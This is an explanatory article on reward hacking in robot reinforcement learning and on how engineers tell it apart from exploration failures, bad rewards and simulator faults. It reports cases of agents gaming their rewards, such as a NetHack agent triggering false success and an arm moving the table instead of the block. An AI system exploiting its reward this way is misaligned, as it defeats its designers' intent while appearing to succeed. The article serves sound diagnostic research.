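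Researchers can watch this happen by planting an exploit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that must reach a series of targets. Holding the arm in one region gives it a false reward, as if it were pressing a button that altered its score. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is reward tampering. Random motion rarely keeps the arm there long enough to matter. But a standard learning algorithm consistently found the exploit once an episode's target happened to lie inside the region, because practising the intended task led the arm to the false reward.

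The same paper models a faulty sensor on a simulated moving robot. Whenever the robot moves fast enough and its contact forces exceed 400 units, it receives a bonus of ten times the force, which adds more than 4,000 points in a single step. Random exploration is unlikely to meet both conditions at once, so an engineer who checked this reward by watching an untrained robot would probably see nothing wrong.

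#### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the pattern precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

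Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the result. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still give two policies the same score when the designer prefers one of them.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because the robot may neglect the kitchen but can't raise its score in a way that leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

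The main theorem is about policies that can act with some randomness, as a policy does during training. Across all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training.

The earlier example of the arm and the cube shows how randomness creates the problem. An arm that always touches the cube earns 20, one that always lifts it earns 80, and one that always knocks it away earns 5. Among these three policies, a higher return never comes with fewer lifts. A fourth policy tries to lift the cube but succeeds only one time in ten and knocks it away the other nine, so its average return is 12.5. Switching from that policy to always touching the cube raises the return to 20 but cuts the success rate from 10% to zero, so the reward is hackable even though a perfect lift earns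 the most.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occurrences discounted. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and a policy's return increases as its frequencies move in that direction. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can always make such a change.

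Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds even for policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and for policies that are almost free of randomness. But with a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies don't all behave alike. Limiting what the robot can do is therefore one way to avoid the problem. Unni Krishnan and colleagues limit their robot by scripting its grasps. Their policy chooses only the contact points and the angle of approach, although those choices still vary continuously.

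The theorem shows that a harmful switch from one policy to another exists, but not that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts disagreements between the proxy and true rewards that no engineer would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if it undervalues some elaborate plan for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a plan.

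*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task, and should set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. This is closer to how engineers use the term. Few would call it reward hacking if an arm lifted the cube in 97% of episodes while a policy with a lower proxy reward lifted it in 98%.

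### Do more capable learners exploit more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms make accurate rewards more important, because a strong learner can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Pan and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 by writing faulty rewards on purpose. They then varied the learner's capability by changing its network size, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the faulty reward led to hacking in five of the study's nine settings.

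More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. An engineer who tests a reward with a small network or a short run could therefore miss a problem that appears at full scale. But four of the nine faulty rewards did not lead to hacking. The settings were simulations of problems such as traffic control, and none involved a robot arm.

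Skalse and colleagues mention HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers had used for years. Better-tuned training produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

Dharna and colleagues give a similar example from NetHack, a dungeon game in which an agent had to find a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent with an additional reward based on a language model's assessments of progress. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. The other monsters then kept changing their appearance, and when one looked like the Oracle, the game's reward code counted the task as complete. This gave the agent an unprecedented 40% success rate. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers attribute its discovery to the new method's stronger exploration.

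An experiment in Minecraft provides evidence on the other side. Baker and colleagues trained an agent that learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. This earned the reward for the item but left the agent with nothing it could use. A version first trained on only the opening minutes of human games did not do this. The researchers think it was already better at basic crafting, so it could go on to earn the larger rewards that require real tools.

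These results are consistent with each other if the effect of capability depends on which behaviour earns the most reward. A more skilled learner is more likely to get past the shortcut when the intended behaviour earns more, as in Minecraft or with a large enough lift bonus, but extra skill makes the reward hacking worse when the shortcut earns more, as it does when the lift bonus is too small.

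### When an unexpected solution is welcome

Some researchers see the same results as evidence of ingenuity. The same kind of search that produced the flipped brick also produced Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in their 2016 Go match. The move looked so wrong that some experts suspected the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, and say that no objective line can be drawn between them.

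Go is an unusually easy case, however. AlphaGo's task was to win, and it was rewarded for winning, so a surprising move that won could not be a loophole. A robot's reward seldom covers everything its designers want. An unexpected solution is welcome only if it achieves the actual goal by a separate measure, works on the real machine, and does no damage that the reward leaves out.

Whether a robot's behaviour achieves the goal can depend on the purpose of the experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes an arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled so that it could not open or close. The arm pushed a small box towards its base, then swept its hand quickly across the table so that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. This would be an excellent result for a robot that has to keep working after a breakdown. But these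 researchers wanted to know what the arm could do without a working gripper, and it had in effect regained the use of its gripper.

Another arm in the collection had to reach points in the air. The search for a good controller took five times as long as before, and when the researchers watched the robot, they found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm still reached the points by repeating a sequence of movements until it arrived. This was a valid solution, so the researchers would have missed the bug if they had checked only the success rate.

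Unstated limits are harder to check because only someone who knows the machine may be aware of them. In one simulation, an arm trained to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. The block reached the target, but nobody had thought to specify that the table should stay still.

The most serious example in the 2026 collection comes from a fusion reactor in Switzerland. DeepMind researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold the reactor's hot plasma in place. On the real machine, it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists there had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team retrained the network without access to those coils, and the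 new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

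## How can an engineer tell why the robot touches and does not lift?

An engineer who trains the arm from the worked example would see the average return climb and then level off near 20, while the arm rarely or never lifts the object. A successful run produces a curve of the same shape, and the chart doesn't show that a return of 80 was possible, so an engineer who logs only the return would see no sign of a problem.

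After a video or a count of lifts reveals the failure, the engineer still has to find its cause. *LEAF* (2026), a study of language models that control robots directly, gives a rough idea of how much a diagnosis helps. The researchers gave a fresh copy of Claude Opus 5.5 one retry at each of 15 attempts the model had failed. When told only that the previous attempt had failed, the copy succeeded in 5. Adding a measurement of the shortfall, such as the object's distance from its target, raised this to 8, and adding a short statement of the physical obstacle raised it to 14. With a tested repair as well, it succeeded in 12, so the repair had no visible benefit in this small sample.

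### What the usual signals show and hide

An average return of 20 can come from an arm that only touches the cube in every episode, or from one that always tries to lift it and succeeds one time in five, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20. An engineer can tell the two policies apart by looking at individual episodes. The arm that only touches earns 20 every time, while the arm that tries to lift has a median of 5 and a maximum of 80. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026), Elle Miller, a doctoral student in robotics, recommends plotting the median, maximum and minimum as well as the mean. She also sets aside 100 simulated copies of the robot to run the policy without its training randomness, since random movements can spoil a lift that would otherwise succeed.

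Miller's "primary debugging tool" is a separate curve for each reward term. In the example, the arm that touches earns 20 from contact and nothing from lifting, while the arm that tries to lift averages 8 from contact and 12 from lifting. The reward in *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* suits this kind of plot because it has separate terms for contact, height and a stable hold. If the contact term is high but the height term stays flat, the hand is touching the object without lifting it. If the height term rises but the hold term stays at zero, the hand lifts the object but doesn't get it to the goal.

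*Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist from the machine learning library PyTorch, also recommends tracking each reward term, because an agent may settle on whichever one is easiest to earn. However, these curves plot what the reward code computed, so a false contact signal produces the same curve as a real finger on the cube. They also cover only behaviour the arm has tried, so they cannot show whether lifting would have earned more.

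RLinf's *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, calls the success rate the most useful signal for robot tasks. The success rate immediately shows when a robot is earning reward without completing the task. It doesn't show why the robot fails, because a hand that hovers, a finger that presses down on the cube and a gripper that drops every cube all have a success rate of zero.

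Videos help to tell these apart, although watching only a few can mislead. If the arm lifts the cube in 5% of episodes, five randomly chosen videos have a 77% chance of containing no lift. When an arm was failing to learn to pick up an object from camera images, Miller found one fault only by displaying the views from all 512 simulated copies together. Some views looked drastically different from the rest because the ground in the simulation did not extend far enough.

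### The same behaviour from opposite causes

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a setting small enough to calculate exactly. In this teaching program, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. Reaching the goal takes eight steps and earns 10 points, and the agent loses 0.1 points for each earlier step. Two pits are only four steps from the start. An agent that falls into one ends the episode and normally loses 10 points, but students can change that penalty to a reward, $R$.

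With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns for going straight to the goal and straight to the nearest pit are

$$G_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) + 0.95^7 \times 10 \approx 6.38,$$

$$G_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R \approx 0.857R - 0.285.$$

The pit becomes the better choice when $R$ is above about 7.774. Jueng trained the agent with pit rewards of 5 and 20, using ten seeds for each. The agent learned to go to a pit in all 20 runs.

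With a pit reward of 20, the pit is worth 16.86 and the goal only 6.38, so the agent had found the best behaviour available under a misspecified reward. With a pit reward of 5, the pit is worth about 4.00, so the agent would have earned more by going to the goal. This second case was an exploration failure. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first misreading this case as reward hacking.

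Ten matching runs with different seeds do not prove that the reward favours the behaviour, because the exploration failure was just as consistent as the misspecified reward. Comparing the learned policies with the best possible policy distinguished the two faults. A computer can find that policy exactly for 25 squares, but nobody can do so for an arm with seven joints and a cube that slides and tips. An engineer can, however, calculate the return of one good lift.

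### A sequence of tests

A practical sequence begins with checks on rollouts from the failed run and moves on to tests that need new ones.

The engineer first logs the task metric using a measurement that the reward does not use. For lifting, this could be whether the lowest point of the cube is at least 5 cm above the table throughout the final second. If the return is high and this metric is near zero, the robot is earning reward without lifting the cube. If the metric is high, the arm is lifting and the fault may be in the reward's own lift signal. If both are low, the arm may not have learned even to touch the cube, which is a different problem.

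Next, the engineer compares the contact and lift flags with the cube's height at each step. If the robot is touching the cube without lifting it, the contact flag should be on while the height stays flat. If the lift flag is on while the cube's lowest point is still on the table, that is a measurement error, such as a tilted cube passing a height check. The contact flag is also wrong if it is on while the simulator records no force between finger and cube. The engineer can also run scripts that hover beside the cube, close the gripper on empty air or tip the cube onto an edge, and check what reward each one earns. Finding no errors rules out measurement error only for the movements tested.

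The main test is to score a scripted or human-driven lift under the same reward, with the same episode length, discount and penalties. In the original example, the scripted lift earns 80 and touching earns 20, which points to an exploration failure because lifting earns more. Under the rule that ends the episode with a bonus of $B = 5$, the same lift earns 15, less than touching, so the reward is misspecified.

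A lift that earns more than touching proves that the reward does not rank touching first, but a lift that earns less does not prove the opposite, because a faster or smoother lift might have earned more. For example, a person driving the arm with a joystick may lose points to penalties on jerky motion. The engineer should check which terms lowered the lift's score before blaming the reward weights.

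Scoring a failed attempt also helps. With $B = 20$, a successful lift passes the test, but failures lose so much reward that trying is worthwhile only above the 60% success rate calculated earlier. PyTorch's checklist suggests watching the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. If the entropy falls early and the cube has never left the table, the arm probably stopped exploring too soon.

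In the fourth test, the engineer starts episodes with the cube already in the gripper and trains again. Zhang and colleagues used similar starts to make their assembly tasks easier, but here they help show which stage is failing. Suppose the arm needs 20 steps to lift from this position. Under the original rule, lifting and holding the cube earns 105 (25 for contact and 80 for height), while leaving it on the table earns 25. If the arm now learns to lift, it was probably stuck on the approach or the grasp. With $B = 5$, lifting earns 10 and ends the episode, while leaving the cube on the table still earns 25, so training favors leaving it there even if the grip is perfect.

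Here are the results the first four tests would give for three versions of the example. The third version uses the original rule, but its contact flag is also on when the hand hovers close to the cube.

| Test | Exploration failure | Misspecified reward ($B = 5$) | False contact signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the trained policy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of episodes with a lift | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
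| Return from hovering beside the cube | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Return from a scripted lift | 80 | 15 | 80 |
| Likely result of starting with the cube in the gripper | learns to lift | keeps the cube on the table | learns to lift |

The scripted lift gives the same score in the first and third columns. An engineer who ran only that test would conclude that the arm needed more exploration and would miss the false signal.

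Finally, the engineer repeats the training with several seeds. Miller recommends at least five. If some runs learn to lift and others don't, the reward alone cannot explain the failure, as with the two runs by Grigorov and colleagues. If every run fails, the engineer learns little, because Jueng's pits or chance could be the cause. Even if each run has a one-in-five chance of learning to lift, there is a 33% chance that five runs all fail.

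### When the arm cannot lift at all

When a scripted lift leaves the cube on the table, the reward is not the first thing to repair, because no policy can learn a movement that the simulated arm cannot make.

*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes such a case. Frizza adapted a working simulation of a cube-lifting arm to a different arm. At first the new arm did not move, even when Frizza replaced the policy with random actions. This ruled out the training and led Frizza to find that the software was scaling the commands down too far. With the scaling fixed, the hand learned to come close to the cube but never lifted it.

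Frizza's policy had no control over the gripper, because the code did not include it among the actions. The cube was also too large for the gripper, and a penalty meant to keep joints away from their limits discouraged fully opening or closing the gripper. Touching without lifting looks just like the result of rewarding proximity too much, so Frizza spent a lot of time adjusting the reward. The changes included new weights, a steeper reward for getting close and an extra reward for closing the gripper near the cube.

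Even after those errors were corrected, the simulated arm could not pick up the cube when Frizza operated it by hand. The fingers sank into the cube's surface, and friction did not hold it. Frizza replaced the detailed finger shapes with plain boxes and changed how the simulator calculated friction. The arm still shook as it reached for the cube, so Frizza made the motors correct position errors less forcefully, and after this last repair the policy learned to lift.

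The robot learned best with the original rewards, and Frizza calls the reward changes "red herrings". But one change helped lead to the underlying faults, because the gripper still wouldn't close even when it was rewarded directly for closing. This is one engineer's account, without success rates or repeated seeds. The manual test is still convincing by itself, because if a person with full control of the arm cannot lift the cube, no reward can fix the fault.

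Poor settings for the learning algorithm can also be mistaken for a bad reward. Miller struggled with a basic task and kept adjusting its reward until an automatic search over these settings solved it. She concluded that the physics, the task design and the choice of algorithm had all been fine. A scripted lift would not have identified this fault. Its high return would suggest an exploration problem, but would be equally consistent with an algorithm that learns badly from what it tries. PyTorch's checklist therefore suggests running the algorithm on small problems with known best returns.

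#### The grasp or the controller?

If the arm picks up the cube but loses it on the way, the fault may be in the grasp or in the later movement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, separated the two by keeping the grasp fixed. Their system first selects a grasp, and a separate controller then moves the object. For each grasp, they ran the controller 100 times in simulation, changing only the seed or adding small disturbances.

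They set aside grasps on an obviously unsuitable part of the object, such as the working end of a tool. For the others, they used the share of attempts that succeeded:

- At 80% or more, the grasp evidently works, so they attributed the remaining failures to the controller.
- At 20% or less, with slips or drops, they attributed the failures to an unstable grasp.
- In between, they discarded the case or gave it a less definite label.

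The condition about slips and drops matters because a controller that fails with every grasp would also produce a low success rate.

Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels to diagnose single attempts. Two of the researchers watched videos of 150 failures from a block-stacking task without seeing the classifier's answers. They assigned 147 to a clear category, and the classifier agreed with them on 93.9% of those. On a real arm, 51 of 58 failures were clear enough to judge, and the classifier agreed with them on 49. Both researchers had helped design the method and could judge only what was visible, so the figures measure how often the classifier agreed with informed observers, not how often it identified the true physical cause.

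The same study measured how wrong diagnoses affect retraining. Across two simulated tasks, policies trained with a standard algorithm succeeded 31.8% of the time. Retraining both the grasp selection and the controller without any diagnosis raised this to 51.6%, and using the diagnoses to decide which part to change raised it to 76.7%. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses among the failures, success fell to 24.0%, which was worse than retraining without a diagnosis and worse than leaving the policies alone.

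### An automatic warning

An engineer with many runs cannot put each one through the whole sequence, but a program can check for the main symptom. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on rewards that a language model wrote for small grid worlds, in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the program warned of possible reward hacking if the mean shaped reward (the score including payments for partial progress) was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 0.2. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the reward might be too weak to guide the agent. The language model then used the warning to revise the reward, up to three times.

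*SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of video-based rewards, uses a similar division. It classifies high apparent success with low true success as reward hacking, and low success on both measures as a signal too weak to learn from.

The rule caught real cases. In one, a generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It earned a high reward while completing the task only about 5% of the time.

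Wang and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and "not proof of reward hacking". In the worked example, an arm that earns 20 by touching sets off the warning whether a lift would have earned more (80) or less (15). The warning also goes off for an arm that has begun to learn and already lifts the cube in 15% of episodes. Whether the reward passes the 0.5 cut-off depends on its scale, and in this example three steps of contact are enough.

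False alarms can do harm because each one prompts a change to a reward that may have been working. The clearest evidence comes from two simulated tasks in which robots run and hop. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while returns were around 2,000. The warning appeared after every trial run, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule for these tasks with a check for falling or stalled returns. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance.

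The evidence from the grid worlds is weaker. On a task called KeyCorridor, average success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the reward-hacking warning, and they concluded that it had been producing false alarms. But each average came from only three runs. Success also fell from 71% to 18% when they switched off a different warning, which could not have appeared in trials this short, so differences of this size can evidently arise by chance.

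No single reward threshold worked best on every task. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 coincided with a rise from 80% to 99% on one task but a fall from 74% to 48% on KeyCorridor, though again there were few runs and the results varied widely. Longer trials seemed to help on KeyCorridor, where all three runs reached 100% after trials of 800 episodes, compared with an average of 40% after 500.

The complete system did well. It reached 97.6% on a key-and-door task and 86.7% on KeyCorridor. To see how much the warnings contributed, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback:

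| Feedback to the language model | Key-and-door task | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, list of common faults and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Scores and list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from a general list of what can go wrong. With ten runs per condition, the further gain from the specific warnings was too small to distinguish from chance. In a stricter comparison, models that wrote the reward only once also received the list. Revising the reward then brought no statistically reliable gain in any of six combinations of model and task. So the rule is useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but there is little evidence that it can identify what to change.

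### Where the tests fail

Some tasks have no scripted solution. A few lines of code can make a two-fingered gripper lift a cube, but turning a pen in a five-fingered hand may be too hard to script and too hard for a person to do with a controller.

As a partial substitute, an engineer can compare the trained policy with the best episodes from its own training (Berseth, 2025, *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*). If those episodes were much better than the policy, the agent found something better but failed to learn it. If the gap is small, poor exploration is the more likely limit, because the agent never found anything better. Across the tasks and algorithms Berseth tested, the best episodes were typically two to three times as good as the final policy.

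In the original example, if the best episode scored 80 and the average was 20, the arm would have lifted the cube at least once, so more exploration might not fix the problem. But the method assumes that repeating the same actions gives the same result. In a simulation with random disturbances, the best episode may have been luck.

An engineer who looked only at returns would also miss a misspecified reward. With $B = 5$, an episode in which the arm lifted the cube earned 15, while the best touching episode earned 20, so the highest return on record still comes from touching. The engineer should therefore search the training records for episodes in which the cube rose, whatever their return. Even one accidental lift can replace the script.

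Several faults at once are harder to deal with, because fixing one may not visibly change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the bonus is too small and the policy also can't control the gripper. An engineer who raises the bonus will see the same behaviour as before, and may conclude that the diagnosis was wrong and undo a correct repair. Frizza's arm had at least five faults, and it learned to lift only after the last repair. It is safer to judge each repair by repeating the test that exposed the fault. If the scripted lift now earns more than touching, the new bonus is large enough, even if the arm still doesn't lift.

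The task metric can also be wrong, and every test in the sequence relies on it. RLinf's preferred measure counts an episode as a success if the robot achieves the goal at any moment. Xu and colleagues also recorded whether the goal was still met at the end. On a simulated cube-picking task, one policy achieved the goal at some point in 99.2% of episodes, but the goal was still met at the end in only 41.6%. Their improved version scored 91.2% and 80.4%, so the two measures disagree about which policy is better.

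For an arm that should lift and hold a cube, the second measure is closer to the intention, because the first would also count flinging the cube into the air as a success. But no measure covers every case. Miller trained an agent to find and lift an object inside a box, using touch and vision. The agent learned to knock the box over instead, and a success rate based only on the object's height would have counted any lift that followed.

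## Why can diagnosis and repair by hand take days or weeks?

An engineer can confirm in minutes that a reward ranks lifting above touching by scoring a scripted lift. To find out whether a corrected reward will teach the arm to lift, the engineer has to train it again, often many times.

### The manual loop

An engineer might watch rollouts of an arm that touches a cube without lifting it, guess that the lift bonus is too small, and raise it. The engineer then trains again with two or three seeds and compares the success rates. If the arm still doesn't lift the cube, the engineer makes another guess. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design.

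The engineer can rescore the old rollouts under the new reward in seconds, but this only shows how the reward ranks behaviour the arm has already tried. Training may find behaviour that none of those rollouts contain. Returns from before and after an edit are also not comparable. Doubling every weight in the worked example would raise the return for touching from 20 to 40 without changing what the arm does.

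To test a new reward formula cleanly, the engineer has to start again from an untrained policy. Continuing from the old policy would save time but confuse the comparison, because that policy may have stopped attempting lifts and the algorithm's estimates of future reward still reflect the old formula. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), abrupt reward changes during training can disrupt these estimates and encourage new loopholes.

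A hand-written reward can also be edited in many ways. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning rewards, describes a hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door. It had more than 100 lines of code, 10 candidate terms and many hand-picked settings. If each term had one weight to raise or lower, there would be 20 ways to change one weight and 180 ways to change two.

### How the hours add up

Suppose the engineer needs five guesses and tests each with three seeds. If a run takes six hours and the computer can handle only one at a time, training takes 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 hours. If a run takes 30 minutes and all three seeds run at once, training takes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 hours.

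The engineer's own time matters as well. With $n$ guesses, $h$ hours of human work per guess, $s$ seeds, $t$ hours per run and room for $m$ runs at once, the total is

$$T = n\left(h + \left\lceil \frac{s}{m} \right\rceil t\right).$$

If watching videos, reading curves and editing code take an hour per guess, the slow version takes 95 hours and the fast one takes 7.5. Five of those 7.5 hours are human work, so even instant training would save only a third of the fast version's time.

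The slow version takes even longer when the engineer works only during the day. Three six-hour runs take 18 hours, so a batch that starts at five in the afternoon finishes at eleven the next morning. The engineer can test about one guess per working day, so five guesses take a week.

If each guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, the engineer needs five on average, but there is an 11% chance that the first ten all fail. The engineer can also discard a correct repair if it happens to fail on three random seeds.

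Published run times vary widely. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Continuous Actor-Critic for Efficient Robotic Visuomotor Skill Learning* (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to grasp an object from camera images, using only a shoulder joint and a hand that opened and closed. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a four-legged robot in simulation on an ordinary personal computer. *Agile But Safe* (2024) trained a legged robot to run without collisions, on a newer graphics card. Its main policy's performance levelled off long before the full run ended, so the table gives the time to that point and the time for the full run. The last column gives the time for 15 consecutive runs.

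| Training task | One run | 15 runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping with two joints (2018) | about 25 hours | about 16 days |
| Walking and fall recovery (2019) | at most 11 hours | at most 7 days |
| Fast running, full run (2024) | about 4 hours | about 2.5 days |
| Fast running, until it levels off (2024) | about 20 minutes | about 5 hours |

The tasks differ too much for the table to measure progress, but it does show how much the length of a run matters. Stopping each run after 20 minutes would let an engineer try about 12 edits in the time of one full run. But short runs can miss an exploit, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so they may not discover the exploit until then.

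A planner can sometimes test a reward faster than training can. *ManiSkill* (Mu, Ling and colleagues, 2021) is a set of simulated tasks, such as opening cabinet doors and pushing chairs, on which training took hours. To check their rewards, Mu and colleagues used a planner, a program that searches directly for a high-scoring series of movements from one starting position. When the search succeeded, it could finish within 15 minutes on 20 processors. If the planner earns a high score without opening the door, the reward has a flaw. But one good plan doesn't show that a policy can learn the task from many starting positions, so Mu and colleagues still had to train policies afterwards.

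#### On a real robot

Doing three runs at once on physical hardware requires three robots, and each one learns in real time. Hwangbo and colleagues say that learning a complex skill this way typically takes weeks or months.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn a backflip. If one physical robot needed the same amount, 15 runs would take 1,050 hours, or about 44 days without a break.

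Hwangbo and colleagues avoided most of this by tuning in simulation. Their policy for getting up after a fall worked on the real robot at the first attempt, and they then raised its success rate to 100% by relaxing a limit on joint speed. This approach depended on an accurate model of the motors. When they trained with an idealised or hand-built motor model, the real robot could not take a single step without falling, and more than a week of tuning the hand-built model did not help much.

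### One repair after another

Classmethod's *I started an MVP reinforcement learning project for bottle grasping and lifting* (2026) is a developer's log of the first week of a project to train a simulated humanoid to pick up a bottle from a table. The developer began with the approach to the bottle, rewarding the arm for reaching a marker near it.

The arm learned to reach the marker, but it led with the web of the thumb, which was a poor posture for the grasp that had to follow. The developer fixed the wrist in place. After longer training, the arm learned to take a shortcut through the robot's own torso, because the simulator was not checking for collisions between parts of the robot.

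Enabling those collisions blocked the shortcut, but the policy then struggled to find any permitted route from its usual starting pose. The developer scripted an approach and used a safe pose from it as the new starting point. From there, the policy reached the marker in about 56% of training episodes.

Grasping brought more faults. The developer scripted the arm's movements and let the policy make small adjustments to 12 finger joints. The thumb closed too early and pushed the bottle away. The developer delayed the closing, then slowed the grip because a sudden one could still knock the bottle over. A dropped bottle had at least five possible causes, including a misplaced arm, a badly turned wrist and a weak grip, so the developer worked on one stage at a time.

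At the end of the week, the mean reward was +1.69 and the success rate during training was zero. But the same policy lifted and held the bottle in a recorded demonstration, which started from a fixed position and left out the randomness used in training. The zero success rate therefore did not prove that the policy could not lift the bottle, though one demonstration is too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

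In the second week, described in Classmethod's *Isaac Lab and PPO-Based Reinforcement Learning Project for Bottle Grasping and Lifting* (2026), the developer varied the bottle's position by up to 1.5 cm in each direction. The mean reward was about +0.91 and the success rate was again zero, figures that by themselves look like reward hacking. This time, playback without the randomness also failed. The scripted arm kept going to the bottle's old position and pushed the bottle or knocked it over, and the policy could not correct this because it controlled only the fingers. Changing the reward would not have helped, so the developer trained a second policy to position the arm.

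The bottle was also unrealistically light, at 80 grams. When the developer raised its mass to 620 grams, about that of a full bottle, the scripted grip lifted it by only 3 mm, and doubling the finger joints' stiffness made almost no difference. The developer then increased the mass in four steps and retrained at each one. During the last step, the policy got worse with further training, so the developer went back to an earlier saved version. That version lifted the bottle in 766 of 768 test episodes, all starting from the same position.

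Connecting the two policies revealed a programming error. A movement that should have taken 60 steps took about 30, because a counter advanced at every physics update and each action had two updates. The bottle was therefore moving about twice as fast as intended when the grasp began, which someone could easily have blamed on the policy. After two weeks, Classmethod's developer had two policies that worked separately but had not yet tested them together.

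#### Faults that interact

Frizza, whose simulated arm moved close to a cube without lifting it, had made contacts very stiff in earlier work with the same robot model to stop the fingers from sinking into objects. This fix caused trouble in training. The gripper sometimes squeezed the cube against the robot's base and sent it flying, and the run crashed when the simulator produced invalid numbers. Frizza could safely soften the contacts only after changing the finger shapes and friction.

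Frizza also went back to the reward to reduce the arm's shaking. An existing penalty applied only to joints moving faster than 0.5 radians per second, so Frizza extended it to all speeds. This helped only a little, because the penalty grew with the square of the speed. The penalty at 0.1 radians per second was 1% of the penalty at 1 radian per second, so the small movements that made up the shaking were still barely penalized. Less forceful motor settings finally solved the problem. Frizza started from a tested reward, and thinks that adjusting the reward would probably have taken up all the available time without it.

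A repair can also work in one scene and fail in another. To address this, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a method in which people set a separate reward for each scene and a program inferred a common reward from them. In one study, 30 people designed rewards for a grid world. In another, 60 people set the reward weights for a seven-jointed arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

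Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than tuning a single reward for all the scenes, and the resulting rewards also worked better in new scenes. In follow-up experiments, the time saving was clear with five scenes but not with three, seven or nine. Participants had an easier job than an engineer who has to wait hours to see what an edit does, because they saw the motion they were aiming for and could simulate each change without training a policy.

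### How well does trial and error work?

The speed of the loop matters because engineers often guess wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that even experts often get a very simple reward wrong. Of the 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

The experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

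#### A good reward in one setting may be poor in another

Booth and colleagues first trained ten agents on each of 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the versions again.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

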